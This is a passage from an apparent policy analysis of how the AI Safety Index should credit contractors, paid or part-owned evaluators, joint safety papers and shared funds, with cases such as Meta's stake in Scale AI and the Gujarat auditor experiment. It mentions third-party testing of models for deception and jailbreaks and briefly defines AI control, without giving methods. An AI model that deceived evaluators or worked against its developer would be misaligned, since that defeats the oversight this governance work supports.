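Counting by primary team stops a company from listing the same engineer under both interpretability and evaluations. But the question does not mention contractors. A company with 40 safety employees and 60 agency researchers could answer 40 or 100 and believe it had followed the instructions. The Institute could fix this by asking for employees and contractors on separate lines, as the OECD and the European Commission do.

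### Should bought work earn full credit?

The argument for full credit is that a safeguard protects people equally well whoever built it. A filter that blocks 95% of requests for help with a weapon is just as useful to the public if a contractor trained it instead of an employee. Outsiders may also be better at the job. Few AI developers are likely to employ many virologists, so marking down SecureBio's questions because they came from outside would encourage developers to write worse ones themselves. Marking down outside work would hurt small developers most, because they cannot afford a specialist for every risk.

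However, a developer that buys its safety work may not learn much from it. When the contract ends, the people who know why a safeguard fails may leave, and the next model will need new safeguards. Relying on contractors is a bigger concern when they interpret the results as well as run the tests, because the developer's own staff may then be unable to judge the advice. A contractor also has no power to stop a release. If something goes wrong, the two can argue over whether the contractor's test was poor or the developer ignored a good one.

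Nobody seems to have compared contracted and in-house safety work at AI developers, so there is no evidence for marking contractor work down by a fixed amount. Giving it half credit would be arbitrary and would treat an excellent outside test the same as a careless one.

How much contractors' work counts should depend on the indicator. Where an indicator measures how a model behaves, contractors' work should earn full credit, because the measurement shows whether the work succeeded. Where it measures a developer's own expertise, contractors should appear on a separate line, and short contracts should count for little. Where it measures decisions, only the developer's own actions should count. If a red team reports 40 ways around a safeguard and the developer fixes five, the developer should get credit for commissioning the test and a poor mark for its response.

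As with affiliates, credit and blame should go together. A developer that takes credit for a contractor's labelling should also be held responsible for the harm if its model learns from bad labels to help with dangerous requests. Whether a firm that the developer pays can also count as an independent tester is a separate question.

### Contract workers' conditions

Labelling and moderation can require people to read or watch disturbing material for hours. Under the EU template, platforms describe moderators' training and the mental and physical support available to them. The Index has no indicator for the conditions of contract workers.

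Bad working conditions can make a model less safe. A labeller who has ten seconds for each answer will make more mistakes than one who has a minute, and a worker who fears losing the contract may not report a dangerous fault. The Index partly covers the second problem through its indicators on whistleblowing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said that their policies protect both contractors and suppliers with access to company systems from retaliation. OpenAI added that some reporting channels, such as a human-resources representative, are open only to employees.

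But poor treatment of contractors is wrong even when it doesn't affect the model. Suppose two developers release equally safe models, but one underpays its labellers. If the scorecard lowers that developer's safety grade, readers may conclude that its model is more dangerous. The scorecard could also count the same fault twice, because rushed labelling that makes a model worse at refusing harmful requests will already have lowered its benchmark scores.

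The Index already covers more than model behaviour, including user privacy and military contracts, so an indicator for labour conditions would fit. It would have little effect on the overall grade. As a tenth indicator in the current harms domain, with equal weights, it would make up 1/60 of the overall score and could change it by at most 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points. A change that small may not influence a developer, but it could still confuse readers about the model.

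A separate published mark for labour conditions would be clearer. The safety grade could still consider conditions that directly affect safety work, such as training, time per task and protection for people who report problems. Low pay would count in the labour mark, where a developer could not offset it with good test results.

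## Does testing by a paid or part-owned evaluator count as independent?

A close tie between a developer and an external tester is a reason to give the developer less credit for the test, even though in most of a scorecard a close tie is a reason to credit the developer with the other organisation's work. Readers value an outside test because the tester should report a serious fault even if the developer would rather not hear about it, and each tie gives the tester a reason to soften the report. A developer's own red team does not provide outside scrutiny, even if it is very good at finding faults.

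An ownership boundary does not settle whether a tester is independent. If a developer owns 49% of a testing company but does not control it, a scorecard that draws the boundary at control and sorts tests only into "internal" and "external" would put that company in the same category as a government laboratory.

Payment or part-ownership can affect an evaluation even if nobody lies. A developer that chooses its tester can choose a lenient one, and a tester that hopes to work on the next model has a reason not to upset the client. The developer can also restrict what the tester sees, or leave the worst findings out of the published summary.

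### What the Index began asking in 2026

The Future of Life Institute judges independence on four dimensions in its indicator for testing before release. Roughly, they are who owns, runs and pays the tester (institutional affiliation), who chooses the tests (methodological autonomy), who decides what the tester can examine (access autonomy), and who decides what the public reads (publication freedom).

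The Institute also changed its survey of developers for the Summer 2026 edition so that it could record all external testing and assess the testers' independence separately. Question 17 asks which organisations tested the developer's most capable model before release. Question 18 now asks about each tester's financial ties (such as a fee or a shareholding), governance ties (such as a shared director) and material commercial dependency. A tester is commercially dependent if it earns so much from the developer that it could not easily afford to lose the work.

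That approach is sensible, but the wording of question 17 undermines it. Question 17 covers only "independent" organisations, which it defines as having no financial or governance ties to the company. A developer that followed this definition would leave out every tester it pays, so there would be few ties to record under question 18.

Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI said they had, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their testers' ties.

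### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's answers

For each kind of tie, OpenAI named the evaluators that did not have it. The table compares those lists with the organisations OpenAI mentioned in connection with GPT-5.5.

| Evaluator | Work on GPT-5.5 | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
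| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR | Early access, no direct evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Deception | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Irregular | Hacking | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| SecureBio | Biology | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Gray Swan | Jailbreaks | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| FAR.AI | Jailbreaks | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

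"Not listed" is weaker evidence than a declared tie, because OpenAI's answer may be incomplete, especially for Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which OpenAI mentions in one reply and omits from the next. OpenAI also does not count the free credits it gives evaluators as a financial incentive, because the evaluators use them mainly for the tests.

Even so, OpenAI's list of evaluators without financial ties includes none of the private organisations it named as direct testers of GPT-5.5. The only named direct testers on the list are two government bodies. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, is also on the list, but it chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and to a longer assessment the two were already working on.

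Google DeepMind says that it checks each tester's independence, including governance and commercial dependency, before hiring it, and that it has measures to ensure that its payments to testers do not depend on their conclusions. But it did not report what the checks found for Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis, so a reader can't tell whether any of them earns most of its income from Google. OpenAI's answer is more useful because an outsider could disprove it, for example by finding someone who is a director of both OpenAI and Irregular.

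Apollo Research works for three of the rated developers, so it probably depends less on any one of them. It may still hesitate to publish something that would put off all three.

### Meta and Scale AI

Meta named eight organisations in reply to question 17. One was Scale AI, which tested Muse Spark's resistance to harmful requests.

Meta paid around $15 billion in cash for a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The shares carry no votes. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal. Fortune (2025) reported that he would stay on Scale's board and that the two companies would do substantially more business together. Wang was Meta's chief AI officer in October 2026, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026).

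The 49% figure therefore dates from 2025. In early December 2026, Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* still described Scale as backed by Meta and said Meta had invested in nearly half of it, but gave no current percentage. A scorecard's publisher should ask Meta how much of Scale it now owns and whether Wang still has the board seat.

A stake this large is a financial tie under any ordinary reading of the Institute's definition. If Wang is still a director, there is also a governance tie.

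Scale has said that it remains independent. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Meta, a customer since 2019, would have no preferential access and would get the same support as other customers, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Meta's stake also carries no votes, which limits its formal power over Scale. These are good reasons to think that Meta does not run Scale, but Scale could still be reluctant to embarrass an investor that owns about half of it.

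Scale's commercial dependence on Meta is harder to judge. Livemint reported that several long-standing customers, including rivals of Meta, stopped buying from Scale after the deal, which would have made Meta's business more important to it. Scale has since sold more to large businesses and government agencies, and Forbes expected its revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026.

None of this shows why Meta listed Scale. Meta may have taken question 17 as a request for all its outside testers. Google DeepMind also listed testers it pays, although the question's definition excludes them.

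The Institute's grading sheet marks financial, governance and commercial independence as "not specified" for both Meta and Anthropic, even though the only tester listed for Anthropic's model is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one of Meta's testers is Scale, which Meta partly owns. The Institute added SpaceX's purchase of xAI to its evidence without a survey answer from xAI, and it could have added Meta's stake in Scale in the same way.

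The earlier Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index listed Microsoft's AI red team among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so it had a financial interest in the success of the model it was testing. A rule about independence has to cover evaluators that own part of a developer as well as evaluators that a developer partly owns.

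### Access and publication rights

Financial independence matters less if the developer decides what the tester sees. The longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI and Meta provided versions of their models without the usual safety training or filters. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject.

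The timing of a test also matters. Meta's external tests were complete before its staff began using Muse Spark widely, whereas OpenAI's finished after broad internal use of GPT-5.5 had begun. A developer whose testers are less independent than a rival's can therefore still have the tests done at a more useful time.

OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval if they test a model after release. Results from before release are covered by a confidentiality agreement, so evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. Requiring approval does not necessarily weaken a report. METR went through such a review and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. Anthropic also lets evaluators publish after a review, with possible redactions. Google DeepMind reported only that it publishes its own summaries, and Meta's terms are unknown.

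OpenAI added that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, as with some US and UK government testing. The testers with the fewest financial ties may therefore tell the public the least, which a score based only on payment would not reflect.

### Independence rules in Illinois, the EU and Washington

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has met its duties under the Act, such as following its own safety framework. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later.

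A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Under this rule, Scale AI could not audit Meta while Meta held a stake in Scale. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the result. A security firm that owns no shares in OpenAI could audit OpenAI for a fixed fee if it had the required expertise.

The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer has an interest in that developer. The clause also covers only the developer and the auditor, not their affiliates. A parent company could therefore own both an AI laboratory and a testing firm without either subsidiary holding shares in the other. The requirement that the audit be "independent" might still bar that firm from auditing the laboratory, but a scorecard that borrows the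 Illinois wording should mention affiliates explicitly.

An auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must describe its methods, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, as DLA Piper (2026) pointed out, so the developer's choice of redactions may be hard to challenge.

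Legislators argued about who would be qualified to do this work. The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that an early version of the bill would let a next-door neighbour serve as the auditor. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that amendments then clarified who could serve. Even after the bill became law, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argued in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession it relies on does not yet exist.

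This kind of audit also does not test a model. A developer with a weak safety framework could pass by following it faithfully. The Act separately requires large developers to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's risks, but it does not require those evaluators to be independent.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must have independent outside evaluators test their models for large-scale risks. Developers are exempt if a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow security rules, and the developer must give them enough access, information, time and computing power.

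A developer that signs the Code also agrees not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission. This protects the tests, since a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them well. Google DeepMind says it does not keep these records, although some evaluators agree to share them. OpenAI offers the same protection on request but says it is not always technically possible before release.

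The Institute's summary includes no limit on fees or shareholdings, so for a scorecard, the Code is a better model for judging access than for judging financial ties.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards. A scorecard can record each appointment when it happens, but it should give no points for independence until the company discloses the auditor's name, owners and terms of payment.

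### What stricter rules could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the strictest proposals. Companies and auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

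The Illinois audit clause has no waiting period and lets the developer choose its auditor. But it bans financial interests outright, so a developer could not keep a conflicted auditor by disclosing the conflict.

Brundage and colleagues treat the depth of an audit as separate from the auditor's independence, and define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best that current practice achieves, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but this is not yet feasible. The distinction is useful for scorecards because an auditor with no ties to the company can still be wrong if the company controls the evidence.

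Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that test AI models, including Apollo Research and METR. These organisations could gain business from more auditing, but they would also have to follow the stricter rules. The paper proposes these safeguards but does not measure how much any of them would change auditors' findings.

There is currently little auditing of this kind to score. The Index has an indicator for independent review of a developer's own safety evaluations, which is closer to auditing than to new testing. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies' models.

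### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that measured the effect of changing who chooses and pays environmental auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

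They worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants. About half of the plants, the control group, continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other half, selected at random, came under a new system:

- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who were drawn at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
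- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's pollution met the standard. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with how widely readings varied between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

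Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the false reports came from the old arrangement, not from a few dishonest firms. It is also a reason to have rules about how AI testers are chosen and paid, rather than relying on their good reputations.

But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without random assignment or back-checks. A scorecard that gave developers credit just for paying into a central fund would be rewarding a measure that the experiment didn't test on its own.

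Applying the whole system to AI would also be harder. A technician can repeat a smoke measurement and compare it with a legal limit, but many AI tests have no agreed limit, and two skilled teams may get different results because one found a better way to prompt the model. Few organisations can test for biological risks, so an evaluator might have to be drawn at random from only two or three candidates. The Gujarat regulator could punish polluters, whereas a scorecard can only damage a developer's reputation.

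Back-checks look like the easiest part to borrow. A scorecard's publisher could pay a different team to repeat a sample of the tests on the released model. OpenAI's terms allow evaluators to test its released models without its approval. The results would not be fully comparable, because early testers may have used a version without the released model's safeguards, but a large unexplained difference would still be a reason to look more closely.

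The Gujarat results come from pollution audits, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI testing. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many AI testers' findings would change.

### The case for paid testing

A rule that counted only unpaid tests would leave scorecards with very little to count. It would exclude OpenAI's private testers unless OpenAI could show that they had declined payment. Governments can test for free because taxpayers cover the cost, but they choose which models and risks to examine. A small non-profit can't hire virologists for weeks without income.

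Unpaid testers can also depend on a developer. If a tester needs early access to the next model, the developer can punish an unwelcome report by withholding that access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and they can do so whether or not they pay the tester.

Payment also need not depend on the result. Illinois prohibits result-based payment for audits, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that their own payments are unconditional. This removes the crudest incentive to report favorably, but the tester may still hope for future work. Suppose a tester earns $500,000 for each model and expects to test three more for the same developer. A harsh report would not reduce the current fee but could put $1.5 million in future fees at risk. A contract that covered all four models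 and barred the developer from cancelling over a bad result would reduce that pressure.

Paid testing therefore deserves credit, and more credit if the contract protects the tester. Part-ownership is harder to excuse, because a developer that wants private testers has to pay someone but does not have to use a company it partly owns.

### Scoring the test and the tester separately

A publisher could first mark the testing itself, out of 10, for the risks it covered, the skill of the testers, and the time and access they had. A thorough test would get a high mark whoever did it. The publisher could then give each tester a separate independence score out of 8, using a scale such as this one:

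| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and governance | Either holds shares in the other, or they share a director | No current tie, but one within the past two years | No tie within the past two years |
| Payment | Depends on the result, or the developer provides most of the tester's income | Fixed fee from the developer, which provides less than half of the tester's income | No payment, or payment from a third party |
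| Method and access | Developer chooses the tests | Tester chooses the tests but has limited access | Tester chooses the tests and has the access it needs |
| Publication | Only the developer publishes | Tester publishes after the developer's review | Tester publishes without needing approval |

The points and cut-offs are a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested them in a scorecard. An affiliate's ties to a tester should count as the developer's own. A tester that scores 0 for ownership and governance should score 0 overall, because good publication terms do not remove a shareholder's interest in the outcome.

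The publisher should report the two marks separately rather than multiply them. Suppose developer X's part-owned tester spends a month on a thorough test that earns 8 out of 10 for testing and 0 out of 8 for independence. Developer Y lets a public institute test its model for two days, which earns 2 out of 10 for testing and 8 out of 8 for independence. Multiplying would give X 0 points and Y 2, although X's model had the more thorough test. Separate marks let readers see that X's model was tested carefully but that nobody independent confirmed the results.

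Averaging the independence scores of all a developer's testers would also be a mistake. If a developer used a public institute with a score of 8 and then added a paid firm with a score of 4, its average would fall to 6, even though its model had received more scrutiny. For each risk, the publisher could instead use the highest score among the testers that did substantial work on it. Under that rule, Meta would get credit for Scale's testing of harmful requests but no independence points for that risk. It could earn independence points for hacking and deception, which Irregular and Apollo Research tested, once it disclosed their terms.

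Undisclosed terms should earn no points until the developer discloses them. The scorecard should label them as missing so that readers do not mistake missing evidence for a known conflict of interest.

The Future of Life Institute could collect most of this information with small changes to its survey. It could remove the definition of "independent" from question 17 and ask developers to list every outside tester. It could then use question 18 to ask, for each tester, about shareholdings, shared directors and the proportion of income that comes from the developer.

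## How can joint research and shared funding be credited without double counting?

Two rival developers sometimes write a safety paper together or pay into the same safety research fund. A scorecard that gives each company full credit counts that work twice. Dividing the credit avoids this but requires a rule for the size of each share.

Most of the evidence on counting rules comes from university rankings, which have the same problem with papers that several institutions write together. Nobody seems to have tested the rules on AI developers' safety research.

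### Dividing the credit for one paper

Suppose a safety paper has five authors. Two work at developer X, including the lead author, one works at developer Y, and two work at a university.

Full counting credits each contributing organisation with a whole paper. Fractional counting by author divides the paper in proportion to the number of authors from each organisation. Fractional counting by institution divides it equally among the organisations, regardless of how many authors each has. Lead-author credit gives the whole paper to the lead author's employer.

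| Rule | X | Y | University | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Fractional, by institution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Lead author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting by author looks the fairest here, although it assumes that all five authors did equal work. Long author lists also distort it. If the university added five students to the paper, X's share would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, even if X's two researchers had done just as much.

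Counting by institution avoids that problem, but the result depends on which organisations the scorecard treats as one. If X and Y had the same parent and the publisher treated them as one organisation, their combined share would fall from two thirds to a half. Counting by author would give them 0.6 either way.

Giving all the credit for a paper to the lead author's employer is the simplest rule, and it avoids double counting. But other developers who contributed get nothing, which could discourage them from lending researchers to projects that another company leads. The rule also fails when a paper has several lead authors or lists its authors alphabetically.

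### Dividing the credit by what each participant adds

A publisher could instead ask what would have happened if one participant had stayed out. Suppose X and Y jointly run a safety project worth 12 points. Working alone, X could have achieved 4 points and Y could have achieved 2.

Without X, the project would have been worth only 2 points, so X can truthfully claim to have added 10. Without Y, it would have been worth 4, so Y can truthfully claim 8. The two claims add up to 18 points for a project worth 12, because both companies count the 6 points they could produce only together.

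Shapley division removes this overlap. The publisher calculates how much each participant would add if they all joined one at a time, then averages that amount over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | X adds | Y adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Y, then X | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley division) | 7 | 5 | 12 |

With two participants, this is the same as letting each company keep what it could have achieved alone and splitting the extra 6 points equally.

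The figures of 4 and 2 describe projects that never took place, so a publisher would have to estimate them, probably with help from the companies that stand to gain. If X persuaded the publisher that it could have achieved 6 points alone, X's credit would rise to 8 and Y's would fall to 4. The publisher also needs an estimate for every possible group of participants, which means three estimates for two participants and 1,023 for ten.

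Shapley division is therefore too demanding for routine use in a scorecard. It is more useful for checking claims such as "this project would not have existed without us", which may be true of every participant in a joint project.

### When counting twice is an error

Double counting is an error whenever the publisher adds up companies' results or reports each company's share. Suppose X and Y write one paper together, Y writes another alone, and developer Z writes two alone. The industry has produced four papers, but full counting gives X one, Y two and Z two, for a total of five. Z's share then appears to be 40% instead of 50%.

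In *Multiplicative Versus Fractional Counting Methods for Co-authored Publications*, Perianes-Rodriguez and Ruiz-Castillo identify double counting as the main weakness of full counting. The method doesn't work with measures whose parts have to add up to the whole.

Full counting is defensible when the question is whether a company took part. If an indicator measures whether a developer mentors outside researchers, the answer is yes even if a rival helps run the same programme. The AI Safety Index also grades companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, so full credit for one company doesn't lower another's grade. But measuring how much mentoring each developer provides would require dividing the work between them.

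The Leiden Ranking, which compares universities' research, prefers fractional counting by author for measures of scientific impact but always uses full counting for measures of collaboration.

### How much the counting rule changes a ranking

The counting rule can change the order of a ranking considerably. According to Top Universities, a rankings website, universities with a strong medical focus tend to fall in the Leiden Ranking under fractional counting, while technical universities do better. Differences among Dutch universities that are visible under full counting almost disappear under fractional counting.

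Research fields differ in how often researchers co-author papers and how often they cite each other. A ranking can adjust for citation habits, but Waltman and van Eck argue in *Field-Normalized Citation Impact Indicators and the Choice of an Appropriate Counting Method* that the adjustment can't work properly with full counting. AI safety may have a similar problem. If researchers who study models' inner workings often write with universities, and those who test models for weapons knowledge mostly write with colleagues, full counting would favour a company that specialises in studying inner workings.

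Nature Index, which tracks papers in 145 science journals, publishes both a Count and a Share for each institution. Its *Frequently asked questions* defines Count as the number of papers with at least one author from that institution. Share divides credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, and the total for one paper can't exceed 1. If a developer had a Count of 40 and a Share of 15, a reader could see that it relied heavily on outside co-authors.

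Full and fractional counts can also move in opposite directions. Bibliometrics Quick Notes' *Fractional Counting* notes that when an organisation decides to collaborate more, its full count may rise while its fractional count stays level or falls. If a developer went from 10 papers written alone to 16 joint papers, with half the credit for each, its full count would rise by 6 and its fractional count would fall by 2. A scorecard that printed only one count would show progress or decline depending on which it used.

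Nature Index generally gives no Share to funders that have no research facilities of their own. A scorecard that copied this rule would not count a paper toward a developer's total if the developer only funded the research. That seems right, as long as the scorecard records the funding elsewhere.

### Counting developers' safety papers

The counting rule matters for the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a tally of each company's safety papers from 2023 to the end of May 2026.

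| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies have none. Anthropic has the highest total, but Google DeepMind led in 2023 and OpenAI led in 2024, so the ranking depends on which years the publisher includes.

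The tally covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models that pursue unintended goals. It leaves out research that mainly improves a model's abilities, papers on models' factual errors, and the technical reports that accompany new models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the tracking site AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute added later papers and five more companies. A change in a company's count after July 2025 could therefore partly reflect the change in who compiled the list.

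In describing the tally, the Institute does not say how it counted joint papers. The totals add up to 127, but if ten papers had authors from two of the companies and were counted for both, there would be only 117 different papers. Papers written with universities could matter more. If Anthropic's staff made up 60% of the authors on each of its papers and Google DeepMind's made up 80%, fractional counting would give Anthropic 27.6 papers and Google DeepMind 32, reversing their order. These percentages are invented, but the Institute could calculate the real ones from the author lists.

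Two other projects have counted developers' safety research. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mapped safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Finke later estimated, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, what share of the same companies' published research was about safety.

| | AI Safety Index | 2024 mapping | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the papers came from | Stein-Perlman's list, extended by the Institute | Keyword search of preprint titles, plus papers linked on company websites | OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs, Google DeepMind's publications page |
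| Who classified them | People | An AI model, with corrections by the researchers | An AI model that read only the titles |
| What it measured | Number of safety papers | Safety papers by research area | Safety's share of all published research |

The 2024 mapping accepted each company's own view of what counted as a paper. It included a research update from Anthropic because the company's website called it a paper, although another company might have published something similar as a blog post. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models estimated that the mapping had missed about half of that research. Another pointed out that the mapping included no papers on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer.

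Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety had been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic seems to contradict the Index, in which Anthropic's safety papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025.

Both results could be right. If a company went from 10 safety papers out of 20 publications to 20 out of 60, the number of safety papers would double while their share fell from 50% to 33%. Finke suggests that Anthropic may have started publishing more about its products.

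But some of the fall may come from missing data. A commenter noted that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched, and Finke agreed to add them. A harder problem to fix is that developers rarely publish research that would help competitors improve their models, so outsiders can't measure what share of all their research is about safety. Google DeepMind's share also looks lower because it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots.

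All these counts treat a short note and a year-long experiment as equal. Finke suggests weighting each publication by its number of authors as a rough measure of effort. For the five-author paper, X would get 2 points, Y would get 1 and the university would get 2. This avoids double counting and gives more credit for larger projects, but it also rewards a company for adding names to its papers.

The best option for a scorecard is probably to publish the list of papers with both full and fractional counts by author. Readers could then see how much of a developer's output depended on others. Neither count measures quality, so reviewers would still need to read the most important papers.

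### A mentoring programme with two sponsors

The MATS programme pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The Institute lists one MATS group, the "Anthropic and OpenAI MegaStream", under both companies as evidence that they support outside safety research.

Listing a shared mentoring programme under each company is reasonable if the indicator only measures whether each company provides mentors, but it is misleading if a reader adds up the programmes. The Index lists three programmes for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and one for Google DeepMind, but one programme is listed twice, so there are four in total.

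The Institute says that evidence for this indicator may include the number of mentors a company provides, but it doesn't give that number for the MegaStream. If Anthropic supplied six of ten mentors and OpenAI supplied the other four, the scorecard could credit them with six and four. Mentoring time would be a better measure, since one mentor may spend an hour a week with a student and another a day.

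Mentoring can also lead to joint papers. If a student and an Anthropic mentor wrote one together, Anthropic could receive credit for the mentoring under one indicator and for the paper under another. Both would be fair, because teaching a new researcher and publishing a finding are different contributions. But the scorecard's publisher shouldn't also count the paper as evidence that the mentoring programme succeeded, unless the mentoring indicator measures results.

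### OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project

OpenAI provided $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. That was about a fifth of the whole fund, which was worth more than £27 million according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

The Alignment Project's website lists 16 backers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several governments' research bodies. The UK government's grant notice *The Alignment Project* shows that Anthropic was already a backer when the fund was worth £15 million, before OpenAI joined. Yet the Index mentions the fund only in OpenAI's record and omits it from the list of Anthropic's support for outside research.

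This omission matters more than any double counting here. A reader who compared the two records would conclude that OpenAI paid for independent research through the fund and Anthropic did not. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the amount OpenAI contributed but not the amount Anthropic did, so the Institute would have to ask Anthropic. Until it had an answer, it could list Anthropic as a backer and mark the sum as undisclosed.

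Funding is easier to divide than authorship because crediting each backer with what it paid gives the right total. If the scorecard instead credited every backer with the whole £27 million fund, OpenAI and Anthropic would together appear to have provided £54 million.

OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project paid for more of the projects that experts had already reviewed. It says the money did not create a new programme or influence how the fund selects projects. The fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. At that average, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects.

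OpenAI would have found it harder to choose those projects without the UK institute's reviewers, and the institute needed more money to fund them. If neither could have achieved anything alone, Shapley division would credit each with 6 of the 12 projects. But OpenAI could have given the money to another fund, so it probably deserves more than half the credit. A scorecard would only need to record that OpenAI gave £5.6 million and that the institute ran the selection.

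One of the fund's expert advisers, Sydney Levine, is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is not among the 16 named backers, and the scorecard should not count it as one just because Levine advises the fund.

### A biology trial recorded under one company

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether AI models help beginners with work that could also be useful for making a virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks with harmless materials. One randomly assigned group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

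In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, but the difference was not significant. More people in the AI group grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of significance. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for trials of this kind but lists this one only under Google DeepMind, noting that the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's record mentions two other trials but not this one. According to OpenAI's record, there has been no mention of a randomised trial since GPT-5's technical report.

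The funding doesn't justify listing Google DeepMind as the only company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding the study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Hong and colleagues also thank the David and Lucile Packard Foundation for a grant. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

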